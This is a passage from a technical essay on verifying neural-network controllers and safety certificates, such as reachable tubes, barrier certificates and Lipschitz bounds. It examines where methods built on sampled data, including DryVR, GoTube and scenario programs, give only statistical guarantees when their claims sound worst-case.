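The proof depends on the third step. Directly finding the largest gap between a network and a polynomial is too hard for current solvers, even when the network is tiny, so Dutta and colleagues cover the region with boxes and replace the polynomial in each box with a linear function. A box may grow only while interval arithmetic proves that the linear function stays within a tolerance ε of the polynomial, and the procedure ends only when the boxes fill the region.

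The network is also piecewise linear, because each of its neurons uses the ReLU function, which passes on a positive input and outputs zero otherwise. Linear constraints with one on/off variable per neuron therefore describe the network exactly, and a mixed-integer linear solver can bound its largest and smallest difference from the linear pieces. Adding ε on each side gives J. To save time, a gradient search first looks for points where the difference is large, and the solver then only has to find a slightly larger difference or prove that none exists.

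For one reading in Tora, the fitted command is 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄, plus quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. The region is a box 0.1 wide in each variable, and the network stays within 0.0178 of the polynomial throughout it. Across the box, the polynomial ranges from about −0.2 to 0.23. A tool that uses only the output range must allow any command in that span at every state, while one that uses the polynomial need only allow commands within 0.0178 of the polynomial's value at that state.

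The replacement check shows the effect of bad samples. The cart's network always outputs half the distance d. In the table below, the samples are corrupted before the fit, but the error bound still comes from the real network.

| Samples used for the fit | Fitted speed | Proved error (network minus fit) | Computed distance after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5d | 0 | 4 to 5 m |
| Slightly wrong | 0.4d + 1 | −0.2 to 0 | 3.8 to 5.2 m |
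| Same speed everywhere | 4.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 3 to 6 m |
| Wrong trend | 10 − 0.5d | −2 to 0 | 2 to 7 m |

Every computed range contains the true range of 4 to 5 metres. The constant fit gives 3 to 6 metres, the same as the crude arithmetic. Bad samples make the tube wider and an "unknown" verdict more likely, but they cannot produce a false "safe" verdict.

Dutta and colleagues tested the method on a laptop, on ten benchmarks with two to four state variables and bounded disturbances. The aim was to prove that every state variable stays between −2 and 2 (the car, which starts at 9.5, must be an exception). Combining Sherlock and Flow* directly failed on all ten. The new method took under a minute on each of nine benchmarks and 18 minutes on the car. Five of the ten show where the time went:

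| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons | Control steps | Time | Fitting | Error bound | Tube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 2 | 56 | 30 | 6.5 s | 2.2% | 16% | 81% |
| No. 2 | 2 | 156 | 50 | 46 s | 1.3% | 43% | 54% |
| No. 7 | 3 | 500 | 20 | 57 s | 1.9% | 93% | 5% |
| No. 9 (Tora) | 4 | 300 | 20 | 37 s | 1.5% | 82% | 16% |
| No. 10 (car) | 4 | 500 | 50 | 1,081 s | 0.4% | 1% | 98% |

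Fitting took at most 2.7% of the time on any benchmark, so the proof took almost all of it. On the first benchmark, the calculation still finished even though the largest proved error was 0.66. The tests also included a quadrotor with 17 state variables and a starting box at most 0.01 wide. The paper reports weaknesses on large starting sets, which need higher-degree polynomials or leave large errors, and on systems whose runs spread apart before they converge.

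Simulated runs can also be used to choose the shape of the bound. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) encloses the reachable set between flat faces, using sample trajectories to pick the directions of the faces and Lipschitz bounds on the network to prove how far out each face must lie. A badly chosen direction makes the enclosure looser, but it is still valid. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses simulations to suggest which piece of the starting set to split next. A poor choice there also leaves the enclosure valid, because sound propagation still covers every piece.

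### When the sampled errors enter the proof

The exact solver in Dutta and colleagues' method relies on the network being piecewise linear. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) is designed to also cover networks with smooth activation functions, or with several types at once. It too approximates the controller with a polynomial plus an error interval, but it obtains the interval differently.

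Their polynomial is a Bernstein polynomial, a weighted average of the network's values on a regular grid of points. They compute a Lipschitz constant L for the network by multiplying bounds obtained from each layer's weights. A known theorem then bounds the approximation error without further sampling, but the bound is loose. For the cart, L is 0.5 and a polynomial of degree one matches the network exactly, yet the error bound is 0.5 metres per second.

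To get a tighter limit, Huang and colleagues divide the region into small boxes and measure the error at the centre c of each box. Between the centre and any other point in the box, the network can change by at most L times the distance, and so can the polynomial, which has the same Lipschitz constant. The distance is at most half the diagonal h of the box, so the two changes together add at most L·h:

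error anywhere ≤ L·h + largest error measured at a centre.

The slightly wrong fit in the cart example was 0.4d + 1. If we divide the range from 8 to 10 metres into ten boxes of 0.2 metres, the largest error at a box centre is 0.19, at 8.1 metres. Adding the allowance L·h, which is 0.1, bounds the error over the whole range by 0.29. The true maximum is 0.2, at 8 metres. With a hundred boxes, the bound falls to 0.209.

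These samples fail the replacement check because replacing the measured errors with zeros changes the ten-box bound to 0.1, which is false at 8 metres. The claim is still worst-case and needs no δ, like the grid-based certificates described earlier. Its premises are also easier to trust than those for a system that engineers know only through data, because L comes from the weights and each "measurement" is an evaluation of a known function.

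The drawback is computing time. If L is 10, the region is 0.1 wide in each variable, and the allowance L·h must not exceed 0.01, Huang and colleagues' formula requires 142 boxes per axis for two variables, about 20,000 in all, and 200 per axis for four variables, or 1.6 billion. On their first benchmark with a ReLU controller, ReachNN took 3,184 seconds to prove that the system reaches its goal after 35 steps, while Sherlock, with Dutta and colleagues' polynomial method, took 41. On the second, the times were 128 and 3 seconds. But ReachNN also proved that the goal was reached on both benchmarks for controllers that mix ReLU with the smooth tanh function, to which neither rival tool applied.

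### Certificates that a solver tries to refute

Tubes cover a limited time. A certificate, which is a function on states whose existence implies a property, can prove that property for all time. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a line of work that trains neural networks as certificates. A proof rule lists the conditions that the function must meet. For a Lyapunov function, the main condition is that its value decreases at every step.

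A learner and a verifier then alternate. The learner trains a network on a finite set of sampled states, with a loss that penalises every violation of the conditions. The verifier uses an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic formulas, to check the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. If the solver shows that none exists, the certificate is proved. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training set and trains again. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

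On the cart, the learner might start with the distances 2, 4 and 8 metres and produce a function V that equals the distance everywhere except for a spike at 3 metres, where V is 7. Each step halves the distance, so V falls as it should at all three training points, from 8 to 4, from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 1. The solver returns the state 6 metres, from which the cart moves to 3 metres and V rises from 6 to 7. Once 6 metres is in the training set, the loss penalises the spike.

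The samples affect only how many rounds the loop takes and whether it ends. A loop that does not end proves nothing about the system. Even if the system is safe, the loop may not end because the proof rules are usually only sufficient conditions, the chosen network may be too small to represent a valid certificate, or the solver may be too slow. Abate lists scalable solvers among the open problems. The solver works with formulas that model the dynamics, so the certificate holds for the model, and it holds for a real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

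### One plan at a time

Some robots get their route from a generative motion planner, a large network that samples a whole trajectory from a learned distribution, for instance in response to an image or an instruction. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) write in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that such planners can have millions of parameters, whereas verification tools can handle controllers of a few hundred neurons. They leave the planner out of the proof. They sample one plan from it, hold that plan fixed, and train a controller with at most 100 neurons to follow plans. A verifier then computes the robot's tube under this controller.

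If a plan τ passes verification, a robot that tracks τ stays safe at every step and ends in the goal region, from every start in the given set and under every sequence of disturbances within the given bound. This worst-case guarantee does not depend on how τ was generated. A randomly generated plan that passed would have the same guarantee, though far fewer would pass.

A proof that one plan is safe does not extend to the next plan. In one test with a planar quadcopter, Nath and colleagues drew 126 plans from a diffusion model. Of these, 78.5% were safe when executed directly and 94.4% were safe with the tracking controller. About one plan in eighteen was therefore unsafe even with the controller, and certifying some of the others does not change that. With a vision-language model as the planner, only 16% of 50 tracked plans were safe.

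Verifying each new plan just before use would close this gap, but it takes too long. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, computing the tube for five seconds of flight (100 steps of 0.05 seconds) took 36 minutes. Nath and colleagues therefore build a library of certified plans in advance. At run time the planner draws a new plan, and the robot tracks the closest stored plan instead. They report 100% certified safety because the robot only flies plans that have already been certified.

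Their paper also contains a probabilistic theorem about how well the library imitates the planner, which a reader could mistake for a safety guarantee. Suppose the planner draws a plan close to a particular new one with probability p, and all such nearby plans pass verification. After C independent draws, the library contains a close match with probability at least 1 − e^(−pC), which is about 95% for p = 0.1 and C = 30. If the library has no close match, the robot takes a route that the planner would not have chosen, perhaps above an obstacle instead of below it, but the route is still certified. The theorem assumes that there are no disturbances, which the safety proof does not.

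Two other premises, the disturbance bound and the dynamics model, can also rest on samples. Nath and colleagues assume a known bound on the disturbance but remark that one can estimate it from data, in which case the guarantee would depend partly on those data. In some experiments they replace the equations of motion with a network trained on simulated transitions. The tube is then sound for the learned model, but whether it holds for the original equations depends on the model's error, which the proof does not bound.

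### How the pattern breaks

The largest error at the sample points can be smaller than the true maximum, so it cannot replace the solver's bound. In the cart example, ten evenly spaced points gave 0.19 where the true maximum was 0.2. The gap is this small only because the cart's network is a straight line. A trained network may have a narrow spike between the points, and no number of samples can rule one out without a bound on the slope. The points used for the fit are the worst choice for this test, because the fit has already made the errors there small.

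With 459 fresh random points, the largest sampled error bounds the error on at least 99% of the region with 99% confidence. But that 99% is measured by drawing points uniformly from a computed region, which includes states that no run reaches, and the real runs may all pass through the remaining 1%. The shortcut also yields a new bound at every control step, each with up to a 1% chance of failing, so over 20 steps the chance that at least one fails can reach 20%. Even with this total, the share of runs that the tube covers remains unknown.

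Some sampled maxima are harder to recognise. One is a Lipschitz constant taken as the steepest slope between sampled points, which may be too low. Another is the best value found by an optimisation solver that runs out of time. Such solvers usually also report a proved bound, and only that bound belongs in an error interval.

The worst-case guarantee can also be lost at the final check. Abate mentions a variant by Rickard and colleagues that removes the SMT solver to handle larger systems and systems without a known model. It reuses the training samples to judge the certificate, so the guarantee becomes statistical. The learner and the certificate can look exactly as before, so readers can't tell a worst-case claim from one that covers only a fraction of cases unless the write-up states which verifier ran.

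Nath and colleagues showed that a certificate can be unreliable without a full check. They trained a safety filter, a network that overrides commands it rates as unsafe, using a published method that enforces the safety conditions only at sampled states. With this filter, 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe.

Testing on more points helps only with failures common enough to turn up. In another scenario from Nath and colleagues, a million simulated quadcopter flights produced seven collisions, which prove the system unsafe. At that rate, a test of 1,000 flights would find no collision 99.3% of the time. The computed tube also touches the obstacle, but as with the cart and the wall, this gives only the verdict "unknown", so Nath and colleagues go too far in saying that the tube immediately certifies the possibility of a collision.

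## Safety certificates built from sampled states

Safety conditions enforced only at sampled states, as in the training of Nath and colleagues' safety filter, may not hold at the states in between. Several research groups also start from sampled states but add an argument that extends the conditions to the rest. They usually fit a barrier certificate, a function whose values show that the system cannot reach an unsafe state.

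### How a barrier certificate works

A barrier certificate assigns a number B(x) to every state x. In the version that Samari and colleagues give, it must meet three conditions:

1. At every permitted start, B is at most η.
2. At every unsafe state, B is at least γ, which is larger than η.
3. From any state to the next, B rises by at most c.

After k steps, B is at most η + ck. As long as this bound is below γ, the system can't be in an unsafe state. If c is zero, the argument holds for all time.

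Suppose the cart is unsafe within half a metre of the wall, and let B(d) = −log₂ d, where d is its distance from the wall in metres. B is at most −3 for starts between 8 and 10 metres, and at least 1 for unsafe distances. The distance halves each second, which raises B by exactly 1, so B is at most 0 after three seconds and the cart is safe. After four seconds the bound reaches 1 and can no longer prove safety, because a cart that started at 8 metres is then exactly half a metre from the wall. The proof only compares each state with the next one, so it doesn't compute a tube.

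Suppose the engineers don't know the physics but can put the system in any state they choose and record the next state. They write B as a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as the squares and products of the state variables. At a recorded pair of states, each condition is linear in the unknown weights, even if the physics is nonlinear. Let h(x) be the amount by which the worst condition fails at state x, so that a negative h(x) means all conditions hold with a margin. An optimisation program chooses the weights, η, γ and c to minimise the largest value of h. Let μ be this minimum. The program has infinitely many constraints when it covers all states. Restricting it to the samples gives a scenario program, which an ordinary solver can handle.

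The size of μ means little by itself. Multiplying B, η, γ and c by ten multiplies μ by ten, but it also makes h change ten times as fast between neighbouring states. The engineers therefore cap the weights before running the solver.

Samari and colleagues' printed program also needs a fix. It sets the condition on start states to zero at every state that is not a start state, and the condition on unsafe states to zero at every state that is not unsafe. Every state therefore has at least one condition equal to zero, so μ can never be negative, but a proof that covers every state requires a negative μ. The fix is to impose each condition only where it applies, as the survey does in a remark on grid samples.

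### The scenario approach covers most states

Suppose a system has four state variables, each between −1 and 1, so its states fill a four-dimensional cube of side 2. A quadratic B in four variables has 15 weights. In the survey's formulation, the solver also chooses η, γ, c, an auxiliary variable and μ, for a total of 20 numbers. Suppose the solver reaches μ = −0.1, so all conditions hold with a margin of 0.1 at every sample.

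The scenario approach requires independent random samples, here uniform over the cube. Its main theorem, which Samari and colleagues take from Campi and Garatti (2008), applies to convex programs such as this one. If the solver chooses v+1 numbers and the number of samples N satisfies

Σ_{i=0}^{v} C(N,i) ε^i (1−ε)^{N−i} ≤ δ,

then with confidence 1−δ, h exceeds μ on at most a share ε of the states. With v = 19, ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, N is about 4,870. A simpler formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + v + 1), gives 6,764. By that formula, lowering δ to one in ten billion takes 8,606 samples, but lowering ε to 0.1% takes 67,632. Confidence is cheap here, and a small violation probability is expensive.

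The number of state variables affects N only through the number of weights. N is this large partly because the same samples are used to both fit and test the certificate. A certificate fixed in advance would need only 1,375 clean samples for the same ε and δ, by the reasoning that gave 459 clean runs earlier.

As with the error of a fitted polynomial, a bound on the share of bad states does not bound the share of runs that pass through them. Suppose engineers sample the cart's distance uniformly between 0 and 10 metres, and the third condition fails only between 2 and 2.5 metres. That band is 5% of the range, but every run is in it after two seconds. A certificate with a 5% violation probability may therefore cover no runs.

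Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, avoid this problem by using whole runs as samples. Their certificate is a neural network, so the convex theorem does not apply. They instead track a compression set, a subset of the runs from which training would have produced the same certificate. With confidence 1−δ, the certificate's conditions hold along a new run with probability at least 1−ε, provided that new runs start from the same distribution as the training runs. A smaller compression set allows them to claim a smaller ε.

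Even this claim depends on known constants. The system moves continuously, but its state is recorded only at certain times, so Rickard and colleagues tighten the condition on B to cover the gaps between recordings. With recordings 0.01 seconds apart, a speed of at most 2, a slope of B of at most 2, and Lipschitz constants of 1.5 for the dynamics and 1 for the slope of B, their formula gives a tightening of 0.01 × 2 × (2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1) = 0.1. If the true Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is 2, the tightening should have been 0.12.

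They also check the conditions on starting and unsafe states only at grid points, which they describe as dense enough for an accurate approximation. These conditions do not depend on any particular run. If the network falls below zero between two grid points in the unsafe set, the certificate is invalid for every run, and ε doesn't measure that risk. Since the engineers know the network completely, they could use a verifier to check these conditions between the grid points too.

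### A Lipschitz constant extends the claim to every state

In the four-variable example, suppose the engineers also know that h has a Lipschitz constant of 5, so moving a distance r changes h by at most 5r. If h were above zero at some state, it would be above −0.1 at every state within 0.1/5 = 0.02 of it. All of those states would violate the sampled bound μ = −0.1, so the region of violations could not be arbitrarily small.

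In the worst case, the bad state is in a corner of the cube, where only a sixteenth of the surrounding ball lies inside, about 3.1 billionths of the cube's volume. If the scenario theorem bounds the violating share of the cube below this figure, no bad state can exist. The claim then covers the whole cube, but it still holds only at the confidence level set by the random sampling. With δ at one in a million, getting a bound this small takes about 16 billion samples.

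A regular grid does better, because its points cannot cluster. Let r be the covering radius, the largest distance from any state to its nearest sample. For a state x with nearest sample x′,

h(x) ≤ h(x′) + L·r ≤ μ + L·r.

If μ + L·r is at most zero, the conditions hold at every state. The argument involves no randomness, so the result has neither ε nor δ. The engineers solve the program and then check the inequality. If it fails, they have to refine the grid or find a certificate with a larger margin.

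With μ = −0.1 and L = 5, r may be at most 0.02. In four dimensions, the corner of a grid cell is one cell width from its centre, so the cells can be at most 0.02 wide. This requires 100 cells per axis, or 100 million in all. Each point requires one experiment that places the system in a chosen state, so at one experiment per second the sampling would take more than three years. Samari and colleagues consider such methods suited mainly to simulators. With six state variables and the same μ and L, the grid would need about 3.5 trillion points.

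If the true constant is 6, the bound becomes −0.1 + 6 × 0.02 = +0.02, and the conclusion no longer follows. The system may still be safe, but the 100 million experiments don't prove it. A valid proof would need about 207 million points, or a certificate with a margin of at least 0.12.

### When the system itself is random

*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) applies the random-sample version to systems with noise. The third condition now lets the expected value of B rise by at most c per step. If B is at most 1 at the start and at least λ in the unsafe set, a run of H steps reaches the unsafe set with probability at most (1 + cH)/λ. With c = 0.001 and H = 100, λ must be at least 110 for this bound to guarantee 99% safety.

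The engineers can only estimate the average in the third condition, so at each of the N sampled states they run one step many times with fresh noise and average the values of B. They add a safety allowance to the condition and bound the chance that it is too small using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a sample average is far from the true value. By the final theorem, the system is safe with probability at least 1−ρ, with confidence 1 − 3δ₁ − δ₂. The δ₁ term accounts for the random choice of states and δ₂ for the noise. δ₁ is counted three times because the Lipschitz argument is applied separately in three regions.

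The proof does not support δ₂ as stated, because it applies Chebyshev's inequality to a single state, whereas the program needs the allowance to be large enough at all N states. With 1,000 states and δ₂ = 1%, the failure probabilities add up to as much as 1,000%, so the bound gives no confidence. The solver also chooses the certificate B using the noise samples, so it can select a B whose sample averages are low by chance. Both problems disappear if the engineers fix the certificate, then draw fresh noise at every state and divide δ₂ by N. With Chebyshev's inequality, this multiplies the number of noise runs per state by N. If B is bounded, Hoeffding's inequality can be used instead, and the number of runs per state grows only logarithmically with N.

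*Data-Driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of this work, states the confidence as 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. It also remarks that tightening the constraints by a fixed amount reduces δ₁ to zero. With random samples this can't be right in general, because all the samples may fall in one corner of the state space, and then only a tightening as large as the constant times the width of the whole space would protect the rest.

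### Estimating the constant from data

In the third condition, h compares B at the next state with B at the current one. The Lipschitz constant of h is therefore at most L_B·L_f + L_B, where L_B and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate and the system. The engineers can calculate L_B because they chose B, but L_f depends on physics they do not know. If L_B = 2, the bound is 5 when L_f = 1.5, as in the example, and 6 when L_f = 2.

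Salamati and colleagues derive a formula for the constant when B is quadratic and the noise is additive. The formula requires a bound on the size of the system's output and a bound on its derivatives, so it replaces one assumption about the system with another. The constant also depends on the weights of B, which the solver has not yet chosen. The researchers therefore cap the size of the weights, solve, and raise the cap if the solver finds no certificate.

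Engineers can instead estimate the Lipschitz constant of h from samples. They take pairs of sampled states, divide the difference in h by the distance between the states, and keep the largest result. With exact measurements, this sampled maximum can be lower than the true constant but never higher, and an underestimate is the dangerous kind of error in the covering argument.

Salamati and colleagues offer extreme-value estimation as one way to try to correct for the shortfall. It relies on the fact that, for many distributions with a finite upper limit, the largest value in a big batch of random draws approximately follows a reverse Weibull distribution, whose upper endpoint is that limit. The engineers draw many batches of slopes, record the largest slope in each, fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, and use its endpoint (the location parameter) as the constant.

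This works in a well-behaved case. Suppose the slope at a random point is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 5. The largest of 100 such slopes averages about 4.95, and the maxima of many such batches follow a smooth distribution whose endpoint, 5, the fit can estimate. The method assumes that the distribution of slopes is this regular near its maximum and that the batches are large enough to include slopes from that region. The fitted endpoint has error and can fall below the true constant. In a noisy system, the slopes are also uncertain because they are computed from estimated averages.

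A narrow spike breaks the assumption. Suppose h is flat at −0.1 around one point in the four-dimensional cube, except for a cone of radius 0.015 that rises to +0.02, perhaps because a neural network controller reacts abruptly there. The cone's sides have slope 8, while slopes everywhere else stay below 5. The cone fills about 16 billionths of the cube, so two million random points, paired to measure a million slopes, all miss it with probability 97%. The data are then the same as for a system without the cone, and the fit returns about 5 instead of 8.

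The grid of 100 million points can also miss the cone. If the cone is centred at a corner where grid cells meet, the nearest samples are 0.02 away, which is beyond its radius. Every sampled value is then at most −0.1, the covering condition holds with L = 5, and the method certifies a state at which the conditions fail. Fitting a different curve to the same data would not help, because the cone does not affect any of the samples.

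A confidence level on the slopes doesn't fix this, because it would hold for only most pairs of states, and the covering argument needs a slope limit that holds for every pair. Engineers who need a guarantee for only most states can test h directly at new random states, without using the constant. A known bound on how fast the slope changes would turn slopes measured on a grid into a proved constant, but the engineers would have to justify that bound.

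### Two papers that assume the constant

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) search for a safe set and its certificate at the same time. A control barrier function is a barrier certificate for a system whose inputs have not yet been chosen. It shows that some allowed input always keeps the system in the set. They use the sampled states as corners of triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) and make the certificate W linear on each triangle. The safe set consists of the states where W is at most zero.

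At each corner of a triangle, some sampled input must satisfy

W(next state) − g·W(corner) + b·L·c < 0,

where g is a nonnegative number chosen for that triangle, b limits the slope of W, L is the system's Lipschitz constant, and c is the triangle's diameter, measured over states and inputs together. The last term covers the points inside the triangle. With b = 2, c = 0.05 and L = 1.5, it is 0.15, and a corner where the first two terms add up to −0.16 passes. If L is really 2, the term is 0.2 and the corner fails. The same data then prove nothing about that triangle.

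The theorem assumes a "known (but not necessarily tight) Lipschitz constant". Strong and colleagues justify this by citing the many published methods for estimating the constant from data, "making this a reasonable assumption in a data-driven context".

Every method that covers all states must assume some limit on how fast the system can change, because without one, finite data give no information about unsampled states. The constant used as this limit can be too large without invalidating the guarantee, but a larger constant requires more data or may make a certificate impossible to find. In the four-dimensional example, raising it from 5 to 10 requires 16 times as many grid points. For a machine with known limits on mass, motor force and speed, engineers can often derive a generous bound from mechanics. If the loop contains a neural network, they can bound the network's slope from its weights,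 as Huang and colleagues do, and combine the two bounds.

The existence of estimators is a weaker reason, because the theorem needs an upper bound and an estimate may not be one. A loose constant is allowed only if it is too large, but sampled slopes underestimate it. One method that Strong and colleagues cite, the reverse Weibull fit of Wood and Zhang (1996), fails on the spike. Multiplying an estimate by a safety factor helps against moderate errors, but engineers cannot tell from the data how large the factor must be.

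Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, reduce the number of samples by placing them unevenly. They start with a controller and a candidate certificate h, here a neural network whose safe set is h ≤ 0. At each sample, they require the next value of h to be at most (1−a)·h − m, where a is a chosen number between 0 and 1 and m is a margin. With a = 0.1 and m = 0.1, a sample at the edge of the set, where h = 0, must have a next value of at most −0.1, which leaves room for an error of 0.1. Where h = −0.5, the next value must be at most −0.55, which leaves room for an error of 0.55.

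Their condition requires L_h and L_f to "upper-bound the Lipschitz constants" of the certificate and of the closed loop. With L_h = 2 and L_f = 1.5, moving a distance r changes the next value of h by at most 3r. Every state near the edge must have a sample within 0.033, but where h is −0.5 or lower, a sample within 0.183 is enough. In four dimensions, the deeper region needs about 1/900 as many samples per unit volume. If the closed loop's true Lipschitz constant is 2, the distance at the edge shrinks to 0.025, and a covering built for 0.033 is too coarse to prove the condition there.

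Mulagaleti and Del Prete correctly require the user to supply upper bounds, and any valid bounds will do. They also analyse how many random samples make such a covering likely. A certificate that relies on that analysis without checking the covering itself holds only at some confidence level.

The wording of either result should depend on whether the Lipschitz constant was proved or fitted to samples. With a proved constant, Strong and colleagues' method supports the claim "from every state in the set, some sequence of allowed inputs keeps the system in the set forever". With a fitted constant of 1.5, the claim becomes "if the system's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.5, then from every state in the set, some sequence of allowed inputs keeps the system in the set forever; the value 1.5 is an estimate from sampled slopes, with no confidence level". For Mulagaleti and Del Prete's method on a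 checked covering, the claim with a proved constant is "under this controller, every run that starts in the set stays in it". With a fitted constant, the claim should begin "if L_f is at most 1.5" and end with the same note on the estimate. All four claims can be called "deterministic" because none has a δ, but in the conditional claims the word applies only to the step from the constant to safety.

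Engineers who can't justify a Lipschitz constant may be able to justify assuming that the system is linear or monotone. Samari and colleagues describe methods for linear systems, where the next state is a fixed matrix times the state plus another fixed matrix times the input. With four state variables and one input, five noise-free measurements from a single run determine the closed loop exactly, provided that they are linearly independent. In a monotone system, a larger starting state always leads to a larger next state, so one step from the lowest corner of a box and one from the highest bound the next state for every start in between. Both methods give worst-case guarantees without a Lipschitz constant and with far fewer samples than a grid requires. Further measurements may show that the system is not linear or monotone, but measurements that fit the assumption do not prove it.

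## Reachable tubes built from a learned rate of divergence

A Lipschitz constant estimated from sampled slopes can be too low, and a certificate that relies on it can then fail between the samples. Some methods for computing reachable tubes rely on a similar quantity, the rate at which neighbouring runs diverge. They simulate one run from the middle of the starting set, bound how far any run from a nearby start can get from it, and widen the simulated run by that bound at every time step.

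For the cart, the middle run starts at 9 metres and reaches 4.5, 2.25 and 1.125 metres after one, two and three seconds. Every other permitted start lies within a metre of 9, and each step halves the gap between any two runs. After three seconds the gap is at most 12.5 centimetres, so the widened run covers 1 to 1.25 metres, which is the exact reachable set at that time.

This tube is sound because the halving rule holds for every pair of starts. Engineers who have only a simulator can't prove such a rule, but they can fit a rate to how quickly pairs of runs separate. The widened run then contains every real run only if the fitted rate is high enough for every start.

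### DryVR fits a line above sampled points

*DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) verifies car systems in which simple logic switches between modes such as cruising, braking and changing lanes. A graph lists which mode can follow which, and when. A simulator generates the motion within each mode. The tool can run the simulator from any starting state but doesn't have its equations.

For each mode, the tool looks for two constants, K and γ, such that any two runs satisfy

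gap at time t ≤ (gap at the start) · K · e^{γt}.

Taking logarithms gives ln(gap at time t / gap at the start) ≤ γt + ln K. Each pair of simulated runs, observed at one moment, is a point on a plot of the logarithm of the ratio against time. The bound is a straight line with no points above it. A linear program finds such a line for the sampled points and makes it as low as possible at the end of the time horizon, which keeps the tube narrow. For the cart, every point lies on the line −0.69t, so K is 1 and γ is −0.69.

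The paper's statistical result says that if k points are drawn independently from one distribution and k is at least (1/ε)·ln(1/δ), then with confidence 1−δ the line fails on less than a fraction ε of that distribution. For ε = 1% and 99% confidence, k is 461. The proof assumes the line was fixed before the points were drawn, but the program chose the line to hold at those same points. The scenario theorem from the previous section accounts for the line's two fitted numbers and requires 662 points for the same guarantee. With 461 points, it supports a confidence of about 94.5%.

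The points are also far from independent. Fan and colleagues typically learn from 10 to 20 simulated runs per mode. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, and each run has between 100 and 10,000 time points, so the line clears at least 19,000 points, all from the same 20 runs. If an engineer instead fits the line to ten pairs that share no runs, and counts a new pair as covered only if the line clears it at every moment, the scenario theorem gives 95% confidence that the line covers at least about 61% of new pairs.

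The experimental results are much better than this. Fan and colleagues drew 1,000 fresh runs for each mode and compared every pair of runs at every time point with the fitted bound. The bound was correct for 96% of the test points with more than 10 training runs, and for over 99.9% with more than 20. This is good evidence that the bound covers most points, but the tube requires a bound that covers every start.

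The oily cart from the opening section, which crashes from a band of starts one millimetre wide, shows the difference. Twenty random starts all miss the band with probability 99%. When they do, the fit returns the halving rule, the widened run stays a metre from the wall, and the verdict is "safe". Only about 0.1% of random pairs include a start from the band, so the fitted rate is right for the other 99.9%, as in the paper's experiments, but the cart still crashes from every start in the band.

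Fan and colleagues prove that a "safe" verdict is correct if every fitted function is a true bound for its mode. They introduce this theorem as a probabilistic soundness guarantee, but it contains no probability. Their introduction also claims that learning theory ensures a function that "works with high probability for all trajectories". Learning theory supports this only for most pairs of trajectories. That result can't make the theorem probabilistic, because a bound that holds for most pairs does not meet the theorem's condition.

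The statistical result doesn't even support a claim about most runs, because it averages over both runs in a pair, whereas the tube compares all runs with a few particular simulated ones. Neighbouring runs may diverge unusually fast from one of those. Engineers can avoid this problem by simulating the middle run first and then measuring how far runs from random starts stray from it. If they fix the shape of the bound in advance and scale it up until it covers 459 such runs, they can claim with 99% confidence that at least 99% of new runs will stay inside the tube the whole time.

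Each mode in the graph needs its own bound, so the failure probabilities add up. The overtaking benchmark has a graph with 12 nodes, and a δ of 1% for each would give 12% in a single pass. The tool also splits the starting set and fits again when a tube is too wide to show whether the system is safe. It did this four times on the overtaking benchmark before it reported "safe" after 208 seconds on a laptop. The other "safe" verdicts took between 55 and 217 seconds. "Unsafe" verdicts are easier to trust, because the tool first simulates random executions and stops if one enters the unsafe set.

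### GoTube and the order of "every" and "probably"

*On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) proposed a sampling method for neural ordinary differential equations, in which a network gives the rate of change of the state. Its theory used interval arithmetic to compute a sound Lipschitz bound around each sample. *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) implemented the method and found that the running time blew up even on a simple car model, partly because of the interval arithmetic. GoTube replaces the sound bound with a statistical one.

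The starting set is a ball, and the tool samples only its surface, because the runs that stray furthest from the centre's run start there. For each time step it does the following:

1. It simulates the samples and records the largest distance m from the centre's run.
2. At each sample it computes a stretching factor, which measures how much a tiny displacement of the start has grown. It also estimates how fast this factor changes from one start to another.
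3. It uses both numbers to draw a cap on the ball's surface around each sample. Within the cap, the distance should stay below μ·m, where μ is a chosen factor such as 1.1.
4. It adds samples until the caps cover enough of the surface for a computed probability to reach 1−γ. (This γ is an error probability, unlike the γ in DryVR.) The tube's radius at that time is μ·m.

Suppose m is 1 and μ is 1.1. A run that ends 0.9 from the centre's run has 0.2 to spare. If its stretching factor is 2 and the factor is estimated to change at a rate of 15, the cap's radius r solves 2r + 15r² = 0.2, which gives 0.067. If the true rate is 40, the radius should be 0.05. The tool then counts starts between 0.05 and 0.067 from the cap's centre as covered, although its argument doesn't justify this.

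The rate comes from differences between sampled factors. Liu and colleagues, discussing DryVR and GoTube together, write that such estimates are in general not guaranteed to be upper bounds. Here a low estimate also makes the caps larger, so the loop stops earlier.

In a manuscript of December 2021, *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) states its theorem about caps for each start separately: for every start y in the cap, Pr(the distance from y is at most μ·m) ≥ 1−γ. The abstract describes a tube around "the set of all process executions" from the ball, one that is "conservative up to a desired probability". Most readers will take this as a worst-case claim with confidence, which puts "for every start" inside the probability: Pr(for every start y, the run stays in the tube) ≥ 1−γ. The earlier cart, on a floor where the slippery spot moves every day, satisfies the first statement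 but not the second.

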